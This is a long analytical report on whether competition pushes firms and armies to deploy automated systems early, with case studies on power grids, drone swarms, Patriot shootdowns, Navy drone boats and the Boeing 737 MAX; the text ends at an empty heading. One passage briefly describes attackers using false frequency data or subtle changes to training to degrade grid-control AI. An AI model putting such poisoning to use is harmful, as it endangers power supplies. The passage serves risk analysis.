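A machine's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% loss of speed releases about 2% of the energy. To release energy at a rate Δ*P*, the machines must therefore slow down at a rate that satisfies 2*HS* × (rate of change of frequency) / *f* = Δ*P*. Rearranging gives

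rate of fall = Δ*P* × *f* / (2*HS*) = 500 MW × 50 Hz / (2 × 4 s × 30,000 MW) ≈ 0.10 Hz per second

This number applies only to the first moments. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz after about ten seconds, and grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically at that level. In practice, power plants and other batteries respond within a few seconds. A grid of this size also keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a large power plant, which can easily exceed 500 MW. The 100,000 batteries would therefore cause a noticeable dip in frequency but probably not a blackout.

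It takes a larger fleet, or bad timing, to cause serious trouble.

| What happens | Sudden shortfall | Initial fall in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 batteries start charging | 500 MW | 0.10 Hz per second |
| The same batteries switch from supplying 5 kW each to charging | 1,000 MW | 0.21 Hz per second |
| They start charging when the grid has half as much inertia | 500 MW | 0.21 Hz per second |
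| They start charging just as a 1,000 MW plant fails | 1,500 MW | 0.31 Hz per second |
| A million batteries start charging | 5,000 MW | 1.04 Hz per second |

With a million batteries, the frequency could fall to 49 Hz in about a second, before most power plants could respond much. Low inertia is becoming more common because solar panels have no spinning machines and displace plants that have them.

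The batteries could also react to the disturbance they cause. Suppose each one stops charging when the frequency falls below 49.8 Hz and starts again when it recovers. If they all stop together, demand drops by 500 MW, the frequency rises, and they all start again. Together they push the frequency up and down, even though each battery's rule is reasonable on its own.

Devices on real grids have reacted in the same way even without AI. In August 2019, Britain's grid lost nearly 1.9 GW of generation in less than two minutes, when demand was about 29 GW. The grid operator estimated that about 500 MW of this loss came from small generators disconnected by their protection settings. More than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC.

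AI could make such coincidences harder to foresee. An engineer can read a protection setting and count how many devices share it. But two companies' learned programs may make the same decision at the same moment even if they share no code, because both were trained on similar prices and weather forecasts to earn as much as possible. A simple remedy is to have each battery wait a random time of up to five minutes before it starts charging. Demand then rises by less than 2 MW per second, which would have little effect on a 30 GW grid.

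### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint U.S.-Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The software gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators took the lack of new alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

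Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines disconnected after sagging into trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed properly. People at neighbouring organisations phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing to confirm the reports and did not act. Just before 4:06 p.m., another major line overloaded and disconnected. Within about seven minutes, the blackout spread to parts of eight states and Ontario. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the overloaded line disconnected could have prevented the blackout.

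The organisation that coordinated the region's grid should have provided a second check. It had a program that combined measurements into a picture of the whole system, but an engineer had turned off the program's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on. For much of the afternoon, neither FirstEnergy nor the coordinator had a reliable view of what was happening.

A rare coincidence of timing between parts of the program triggered the bug. General Electric, which made the software, said it had run for more than three million hours without the fault. By the rule of three, that record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault occurs less than about once per million hours. A hundred control rooms running the software around the clock would accumulate a million hours in 14 months, so the record was compatible with a failure somewhere nearly every year. Better testing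 might not have found a bug this rare.

No AI was involved, but the case is relevant to AI assistants because the software only advised operators and never operated a switch. When it failed, operators with an hour to act did nothing. A language model that summarises alarms could fail even less obviously, by producing a fluent summary from old data. Stewart and colleagues describe "watchdog" programs that some utilities use to check the AI's input data and processing time and raise an alert if something looks wrong. FirstEnergy needed a similar check, which would have cost very little compared with the blackout.

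### What the inquiries found in Spain and Portugal

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and the last customers got it back about 17 hours later. At least eight people may have died, some from candle fires or home generator exhaust. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel in March 2026.

Power and voltage on the grid began to swing before the blackout. Operators followed an agreed procedure that reduced the swings but raised the voltage, because it left some lines more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes what happened next.

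| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The disconnected generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Some small generators, such as household solar panels, also switched off, according to one company that makes their electronics. The grid automatically disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but that couldn't fix the high voltage.

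Several safeguards had failed at once. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants that were meant to control the voltage did so poorly. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

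Spain's government had published its own findings in June 2025. The energy minister blamed technical failures and "poor planning" by the grid's operators, who had not found a replacement for a plant that was supposed to help balance fluctuations. Euronews (2025) reported that the minister ruled out a cyberattack.

Neither inquiry listed AI among the causes. If anything, the grid had too little automation, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* drew the same conclusion from the panel's report. Operators switching equipment by hand could not keep up with a collapse that took 24 seconds. The missing automation did not require a neural network. ENTSO-E (2026) said its recommendations relied on technology that could already be deployed, and automatic switches and renewable plants that respond to voltage are ordinary engineering.

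Delay had also done harm. UKERC notes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. This weakens any argument that a grid is safest when nobody changes it. The inquiry also shows the risk of relying on a single model of failure. It found that much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, so an engineer who had studied only the frequency formula would have missed the danger.

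### Which uses are worth the risk?

Stewart and colleagues rank uses of AI by how much harm could follow if an attacker or a fault corrupted the system, considering the size and length of a power cut, the danger to life, the cost and several other effects. They separately rank uses by the harm from going without AI. Three uses in their worked examples appear on both lists.

| Use | Harm if the AI goes wrong | Harm from not adopting AI |
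|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Locating faults on the grid | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous control of protection and emergency response | Highest | Moderate |

On these rankings, the case for AI is strongest in locating faults. The report argues that without AI, power cuts may be larger and last longer, and crews may be slower to find a fallen line that could start a wildfire. Outage management appears only in the report's examples of not adopting AI, and the harm is ranked as moderate because customers would wait longer for power and repairs would cost more.

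Autonomous control has the worst balance of risk and benefit, because it could do the most harm and grids would lose only a moderate amount by going without it. Stewart and colleagues write that an attacker could, for example, use false frequency data to make the software split the grid when nothing was wrong, or make small changes to its training that gradually made it worse at stabilising the system. They advise keeping people in charge of high-impact actions such as opening a transmission breaker, but letting software write messages to customers by itself.

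The rankings are expert judgments, not measurements, and the authors warn that a moderate risk at one utility may be a high one at another. They based the harm ranking on a list of attacks, so it may underrate ordinary mistakes. The low ranking for maintenance seems inconsistent with their comment that undetected wear could lead to "catastrophic failures and costly replacements". Still, the main result is plausible. AI that helps people find a problem offers much of the benefit without the risk of letting it act in milliseconds.

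Stewart and colleagues expect grids to become too complex for people to manage unaided, as millions of batteries, solar panels and data centres change their behaviour by the minute. They also warn that operators who leave more to AI may lose the skill to work without it, the problem Bainbridge described in factories. A utility could then become unable to switch the AI off safely, even if nobody decided to make it essential.

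### Who is in a hurry?

The clearest sign of competition is that software vendors are racing to add AI to their products, which Stewart and colleagues attribute to a wish to look modern. The vendor gains the sale, but the utility and its customers suffer if a poor version causes a power cut. Stewart and colleagues also say it may be unclear who is liable if AI causes an accident on the grid. A vendor that expects to pay for little of the harm has the same incentive to rush as the firms in the launch game.

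Small utilities are the most exposed. They often buy software from outside suppliers and have little power to demand changes. Stewart and colleagues expect many of them to adopt AI despite the risks because they fear missing out on savings. Regulators also watch small utilities less closely, which has already let many move to cloud software faster than larger ones. But a mistake at a small utility would usually black out fewer people.

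CSIS forecasts that data centres in the United States will need 84 GW by 2030. Robb (2026) said in testimony for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, that electricity demand is growing faster than supply. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC found in its 2026 review that reliability had improved by some measures but that new risks were shrinking the margin for error. Grid operators therefore have good reason to want better tools, even though they have less room for the mistakes that come with adopting them.

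Much of this urgency concerns planning rather than live control. Before a new power plant can connect, engineers must study how it will affect the grid. At the Southwest Power Pool, which coordinates the grid in parts of the central United States, these studies take 18 to 27 months. The organisation hopes AI will cut that by up to 80%, to about four or five months. A flawed study could lead to an unsafe connection being approved, but engineers would have time to find the error before the plant was running. Applicants can also still choose a conventional study.

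The US government also wants faster adoption. CSIS notes that the government's AI Action Plan calls slow adoption of AI an obstacle. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operations and real-time support for operators. Stewart and colleagues describe a race with China in which acting fast, and even failing fast, are useful qualities, but failing fast is an awkward principle for a grid because the public bears the consequences.

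Utilities have much weaker reasons to rush. Most households can't switch to another company's wires, so a utility wins no customers by being the first to use AI. In the launch game, a firm with no extra sales to gain from an early launch would wait if it bore even a small share of the harm. A utility also usually needs its regulator's approval to charge customers for new spending. If the regulator refuses, shareholders pay for the software, and if the software causes a blackout, managers take the blame. New York has already begun to audit its utilities' use of AI, citing a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

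These brakes work less well on companies that run fleets of home batteries. They compete for customers and earn money by responding to prices, and their software already acts without a person approving each decision. A company that adds the random delay that would protect the grid may lose a little income to one whose batteries respond at once. Each fleet may be too small to do much damage alone, so each company can reasonably regard its own contribution as harmless. A grid operator could solve this by requiring every fleet to spread out its response, but it would first need to know how many batteries there are and what makes them switch.

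## Are armed forces fielding drone swarms before they work reliably?

In a drone swarm, one person launches a group of drones and software decides what each one does. Armies want swarms because a single soldier could then do the work of many pilots. There is good evidence that armed forces are buying swarms before anyone has shown that they work. There is much less evidence that armed forces are using unready swarms in combat, because the few swarms reported there are small and people still choose where they attack.

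### Swarms, crowds and single drones

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. If one finds a target or crashes, the others adjust without waiting for a person to redirect them. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) cites Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones, which people often call swarms, as an example of how people overuse the word. If each Shahed follows its own preset route, the group isn't a swarm, however many drones it includes.

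Many drones can also steer themselves on the final approach to a target. The pilot marks the target on the video feed, and the drone follows it even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This isn't swarming either, because a drone can do it alone.

| | What coordinates the drones | Combat use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many drones flown singly | Nothing, apart from pilots talking to each other | Routine on both sides in Ukraine |
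| A drone that guides its last approach | Nothing, since it follows the target its pilot marked | Common in Ukraine |
| A group with one operator | A central program that plans the routes | Cargo flights at the Ukrainian front |
| A swarm | The drones themselves, by sharing information | Small groups in Ukraine, with little public detail |

The cargo flights are the best documented use of group control. An operator marks an area on a map, a program calculates routes that keep the drones apart, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month with the system's help, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026).

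The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from the start-up Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones worked out which would strike and when. Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already used swarm systems and that NATO needed to follow quickly.

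A demonstration by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland shows some of what Western firms can do. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes five small drones taking off in formation towards an old British tank. The operator recognised the target, picked five points on it from the lead drone's video and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with chalk-filled dummy bombs. There is no well-documented case of a large swarm finding and attacking targets it chose itself in battle.

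### How a swarm can fail

The most obvious failure is attacking the wrong target. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, so a drone that correctly identifies a vehicle's model may still be unable to distinguish one army's vehicles from the other's. Decoys make identifying targets harder.

A lost link can be just as dangerous. Armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, so the software is most useful when nobody can stop it. A drone that loses contact needs a standing instruction, such as to return, land or carry on. Carrying on is risky if civilians have arrived or a commander has called off the attack. In a swarm, a broken link may also split the group, and each half may treat the other as lost and take over its tasks.

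Drones that share information also share mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 drones has a 1% chance of mistaking a bus for a military truck. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 make the mistake is practically zero, but if the other 19 accept the first drone's label, the chance is 1%.

Having the drones check each other helps only if they make different mistakes. If each drone is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of the same software may all misread an unfamiliar object in the same way, which leaves the risk close to 1%.

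Two opposing automated systems could also react to each other faster than people can follow. If each takes a fifth of a second to answer the other's last move, they make 25 moves between them in the five seconds an operator might need to understand the display. There is no clear military example yet, but something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Opposing armies have no shared safeguard to pause the fighting, which gives some support to Turchin and Denkenberger's view that drone swarms would mainly add to instability.

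### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

The best-documented precedent for automated attacks going wrong long predates drone swarms and involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked a full picture of the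 airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The software had misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had set the system to fire automatically but kept the launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, they received an order to ready the launchers, and the system fired without further command.

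The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the roughly 11 targets that the Patriots hit were friendly aircraft, although this was only about one shootdown per 20,000 friendly flights.

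The Patriots did very well against missiles, so a test using only missiles would have given an excellent result without revealing the danger to friendly aircraft. Swarms need to be tested with many more harmless objects than targets, because most of what they encounter will be harmless.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but human approval did not prevent the mistake, because the crew had little time and almost everything they knew came from the system that had misidentified the aircraft. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so the inquiry could identify which criteria were too broad. Investigators may not be able to do that with a neural network.

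### What Replicator delivered

In August 2023, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. The programme cost $1 billion, according to Reuters.

The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the deadline, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). MeriTalk reported that T.S. Allen, who had run the programme until a few months earlier, confirmed that his team had delivered hundreds but said thousands more were "rolling off the assembly line". The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

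Missing a deadline is almost the opposite of premature deployment. Officials may have held back drones that weren't ready, or factories may have been slow, and the public record doesn't show which. But the public argument was mostly about how many drones had arrived, which doesn't show whether they work. A target number and a date also give a programme's managers a reason to accept drones that may not work reliably.

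### Collisions off California

The Navy's tests of drone boats are better evidence of reliability. In July 2025, one boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, another boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, which are rivals.

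A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but rescuers reached him and he declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive traces the accident to an "inadvertent command" from a person. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined human error with software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

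The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Nobody has publicly shown that its software caused either accident.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a larger failure from a Navy exercise that May, in which more than a dozen boats using software from the start-up Anduril rejected commands and stopped as a precaution. Navy personnel warned that similar failures could cause deaths. Anduril replied that failing in tests was a normal part of its development. Stopping is sensible for a boat on its own, but a stopped boat is a hazard to others nearby, as the July collision showed.

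All this happened in tests, which is where such faults should appear. The purchasing schedule is more worrying, because the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Engineers can update the software later, so the purchases weren't necessarily a waste, but a commander in a crisis would have had the boats before anyone had shown that they could work together.

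### New commands and few test results

The Pentagon has reorganised its drone work several times since Replicator's deadline. It moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and put the programme's second phase, which buys defences against small drones, under a separate task force. That task force made its first purchase in January 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that by July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered a single manager for unmanned systems.

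In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Under a memo of 30 November, it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission statement covers building drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, but doesn't mention reliability. A mission statement wouldn't normally include a test standard, but the public has learned far more about these new organisations than about how their drones perform.

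### Why armies are in a hurry

Ukraine has the most urgent reason to field drone swarms before they work reliably. Russia has far more soldiers, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. Ukraine's military says that battlefield technology changes every few months and that faster innovation is crucial for survival, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. If the enemy changes its methods every three months, it will have changed them four times by the end of a year of testing, and the early results will be out of date.

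US military leaders say they need drone swarms to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, Reuters reports. Ukraine's successful sea drones are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. The Navy is therefore attempting something harder than what has worked in Ukraine, but it has more time to test because it is preparing for a war that may never happen.

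President Trump's order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says competitors are using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also demands rigorous testing, but doesn't say whether speed or testing should take priority if they conflict.

Start-ups also have financial reasons to hurry. Investors valued Saronic at $4 billion when federal records showed that it had received at least $20 million from prototype agreements and it had not yet announced a major contract. Most of that value depended on future orders, which Saronic had to win against BlackSea and other competitors. Auterion's chief executive likes to invite visiting investors to drive the tank that his drones attack. A demonstration that impresses investors may reveal little about how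 the drones would perform against an enemy.

### The case for moving fast

A Pentagon spokesperson defended the boat tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". This approach makes sense when two unmanned boats collide, because the Navy loses some equipment but learns about faults that each supplier, testing alone, might never have found. It works less well when people are nearby, as the captain of the support boat was. It also depends on engineers at other companies learning what went wrong, which secrecy makes harder.

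Soldiers also die when weapons arrive late. Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, estimated that letting a drone guide its own last approach could raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of about seven. For soldiers under attack, a year's delay in getting such software could be disastrous. But a hit rate doesn't count attacks on the wrong targets. The case for early use is therefore weakest for drones that choose targets near civilians and strongest for cargo drones, which can take soldiers off dangerous supply routes and mostly risk losing their loads.

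To make the harm from delay more visible, Hegseth told officials in November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This corrects a real bias, since a weapon's test report rarely includes the people who died because they didn't have it. But officials will tend to approve too much if their refusals are recorded and the harm from their approvals is not.

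### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that it has passed realistic tests, that operators can understand it and that engineers can correct it quickly.

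Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Auterion drones would probably qualify, because the operator selected the tank, even though the drones flew the attack themselves. The exemptions also cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery would often fit that description, so the reviews might not cover the kind of system that shot down the Tornado.

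All armed systems under the directive, including the exempt ones, must still be rigorously tested against "adaptive adversaries". Engineers must also test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened safety features. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. A weapon must do its job with an acceptable risk of unintended attacks, and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. In a war like Ukraine's, such changes could happen several times a year. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", but the waiver clause doesn't cover the separate testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

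NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. One debate is about the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when a separate drone carries the explosive.

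In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would put the reviews into law and create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work against realistic enemies. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

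## Is competition the cause?

Most of the firms in the earlier cases had rivals, but so do most firms that never hurt anyone. To blame competition for a premature deployment, one needs a reason to think the firm would have waited longer or tested more without its rivals.

If competition causes premature deployment, companies should launch earlier and accept thinner safety margins where rivalry is stronger, and become more cautious when a strong rival leaves. Their internal records should also show managers skipping tests to save time because of what a competitor was doing, not just because of a budget or an impatient investor.

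### Other explanations

At least five other things could produce the same early launch.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits well |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Managers think the system is ready and would launch even without rivals | Uber's switch to one operator, if the NTSB's vice chairman was right about it |
| Weak safety culture | Nobody checks risky decisions, even when there is plenty of time | Uber's lack of a safety division, and Cruise's reports to NHTSA |
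| Hard technical problems | Careful firms fail too, in situations nobody thought to test | The Cruise car that dragged a woman |
| Weak regulation | Firms launch sooner where the rules ask for less | Uber's tests in Arizona |
| Real public need | People accept an unproven system because waiting also costs lives | Drones in Ukraine |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Lax rules explain why nobody stopped Uber in Arizona, but not why Uber wanted to put more cars on the road with fewer people in each. Overconfidence is the hardest to separate from competition, because a firm that overrates its system may launch just as early as one that fears its rivals, and only their private messages would show the difference.

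### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied rivalry and safety in industries with far more data than robotaxis, and some of the clearest results come from garages. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million exhaust tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, and a station that fails it may lose the customer and years of repair work. For each additional station within 0.2 miles, the pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor led a station to pass roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

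Other explanations don't fit this pattern well. Stations that tested only one organisation's own vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more stations operated nearby. Among the other stations, new ones responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars built before the 2001 model year, whose test results mechanics could manipulate more easily, and by almost nothing for newer cars.

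In Chile, the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each area, which makes the effect of a new competitor easier to measure. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) followed 15 million inspections of older cars. When a competitor arrived, the pass rate at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For exhaust tests, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Measured air pollution rose by about 20%. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents, perhaps because drivers learned about faulty brakes from the inspection and repaired them later anyway.

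The effect was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival, which may explain why one more station made so little difference in New York, where most stations already had several rivals. If AI markets work the same way, going from one company to two could matter more than going from five to six. But the inspectors were selling certificates, and most of their customers preferred a lenient inspection, unlike robotaxi passengers, who want the brakes tested properly. The result therefore applies most directly to private firms that assess other companies' safety.

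The closest parallel to a race to launch may be in biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database that scores their quality. A scientist who keeps improving a structure risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished their structures sooner and at lower quality. In the most competitive races, they deposited their work two months faster, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The parallel is limited, because scientists can redo a poor structure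 and didn't need a regulator's approval to deposit it.

### Money, recalls and evidence on the other side

A company may also cut safety because it is short of money, whether or not it has a strong rival. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, allowing for the length of their flights, their experience and the general improvement in aviation. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

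The result is shaky in that basic version, since its 95% interval runs from about 14% fewer accidents to slightly more. It became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so managers who were better at both profits and safety can't explain it. The link seemed strongest among smaller airlines and was absent among the largest, which fits the worry about start-ups running out of cash. But Rose measured profit, not competition, and an airline can also lose money because of a recession or bad management.

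A more direct test of competition came in 1978, when the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes, which let new airlines enter and made the old ones compete on price. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The government had kept its safety rules, so airlines facing much more competition still weren't free to skip maintenance.

A later study complicates the link with profits. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The risk was therefore highest at airlines close to their targets, where a small saving might determine whether they met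 them. If that is right, a launch date or a revenue target could do harm even in a firm with no serious competitor.

Studies of product recalls are harder to interpret. Ball, Shah and Wowak examined 939 drug recalls by 64 firms and linked competition to more recalls for manufacturing problems. Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak worked, reports that competition may also have led makers of generic drugs to hold back recalls that were left to their judgment. Competition could therefore increase defects while reducing recalls, so a company with few recalls may have safe products or may be holding recalls back.

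However, some evidence suggests that competition discourages misconduct. In research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), firms whose products faced stronger competitive threats were less likely to commit misconduct, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between firms. This is probably because customers can punish a dishonest firm more easily when they can buy elsewhere. Misconduct covers much more than unsafe products, though, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

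Cooperation between rivals can also do harm. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues studied carmakers that colluded over pollution rules instead of competing to meet them, and estimated the loss to society at €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. In the launch game, a pact between two firms made everyone safer because they agreed to wait, but firms can just as easily agree to do less.

These results mostly fit the conditions already described for competition to make products safer, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The inspection studies add a case where customers prefer the more harmful service.

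### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-documented case of rivalry shaping an automated control system. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress, prosecutors and accident investigators then obtained thousands of internal records, and the House transportation committee described many of them in its 2020 report.

In December 2010, Airbus, Boeing's only serious rival in large jets, announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling plane with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering designing an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing quickly offered the airline a 737 with new engines, before Boeing's board had approved the plane. Boeing probably would not have made that decision then without competition from Airbus.

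The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new plane without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

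MCAS took readings from only one of the two sensors on the plane's nose. In 2016, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further than in the original design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the plane, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training officials did not know about the extension, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. On both fatal flights, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

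The records contain strong evidence that competition influenced the choice of plane and fairly strong evidence that it contributed to the secrecy about MCAS, since an aircraft that needed no retraining was easier to sell. The evidence linking competition to the single sensor is much weaker. Boeing's engineers had underrated the danger of a false activation, and the certification rules allowed them to rely on one sensor because of that lower rating. Comparing two sensors would not have required a new aircraft or years of delay. Boeing also had some time to spare, since it delivered the first MAX in May 2017, months ahead of its original schedule. Poor analysis and weak oversight explain the single sensor better than a shortage of time.

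Several features of the MAX case apply to AI. The software had considerable control over the plane, its makers relied on a person to catch its mistakes, and they made it more powerful after regulators had assessed it. As with the garages, the paying customers also wanted something that made the product less safe, and other people died as a result.

The analogy is limited because MCAS, unlike a neural network, followed a simple rule that engineers could check in advance. Boeing also benefited from playing down its automation, whereas Tesla and its competitors promote theirs as a reason to buy the car. Finally, people study the MAX because it crashed, so it can show how competition leads to an unsafe design, but not how often. Airbus faced the same competition and the A320neo has no comparable crash record, though Airbus started from a newer design with more room under the wings for large engines.

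### Same rivals, different behaviour

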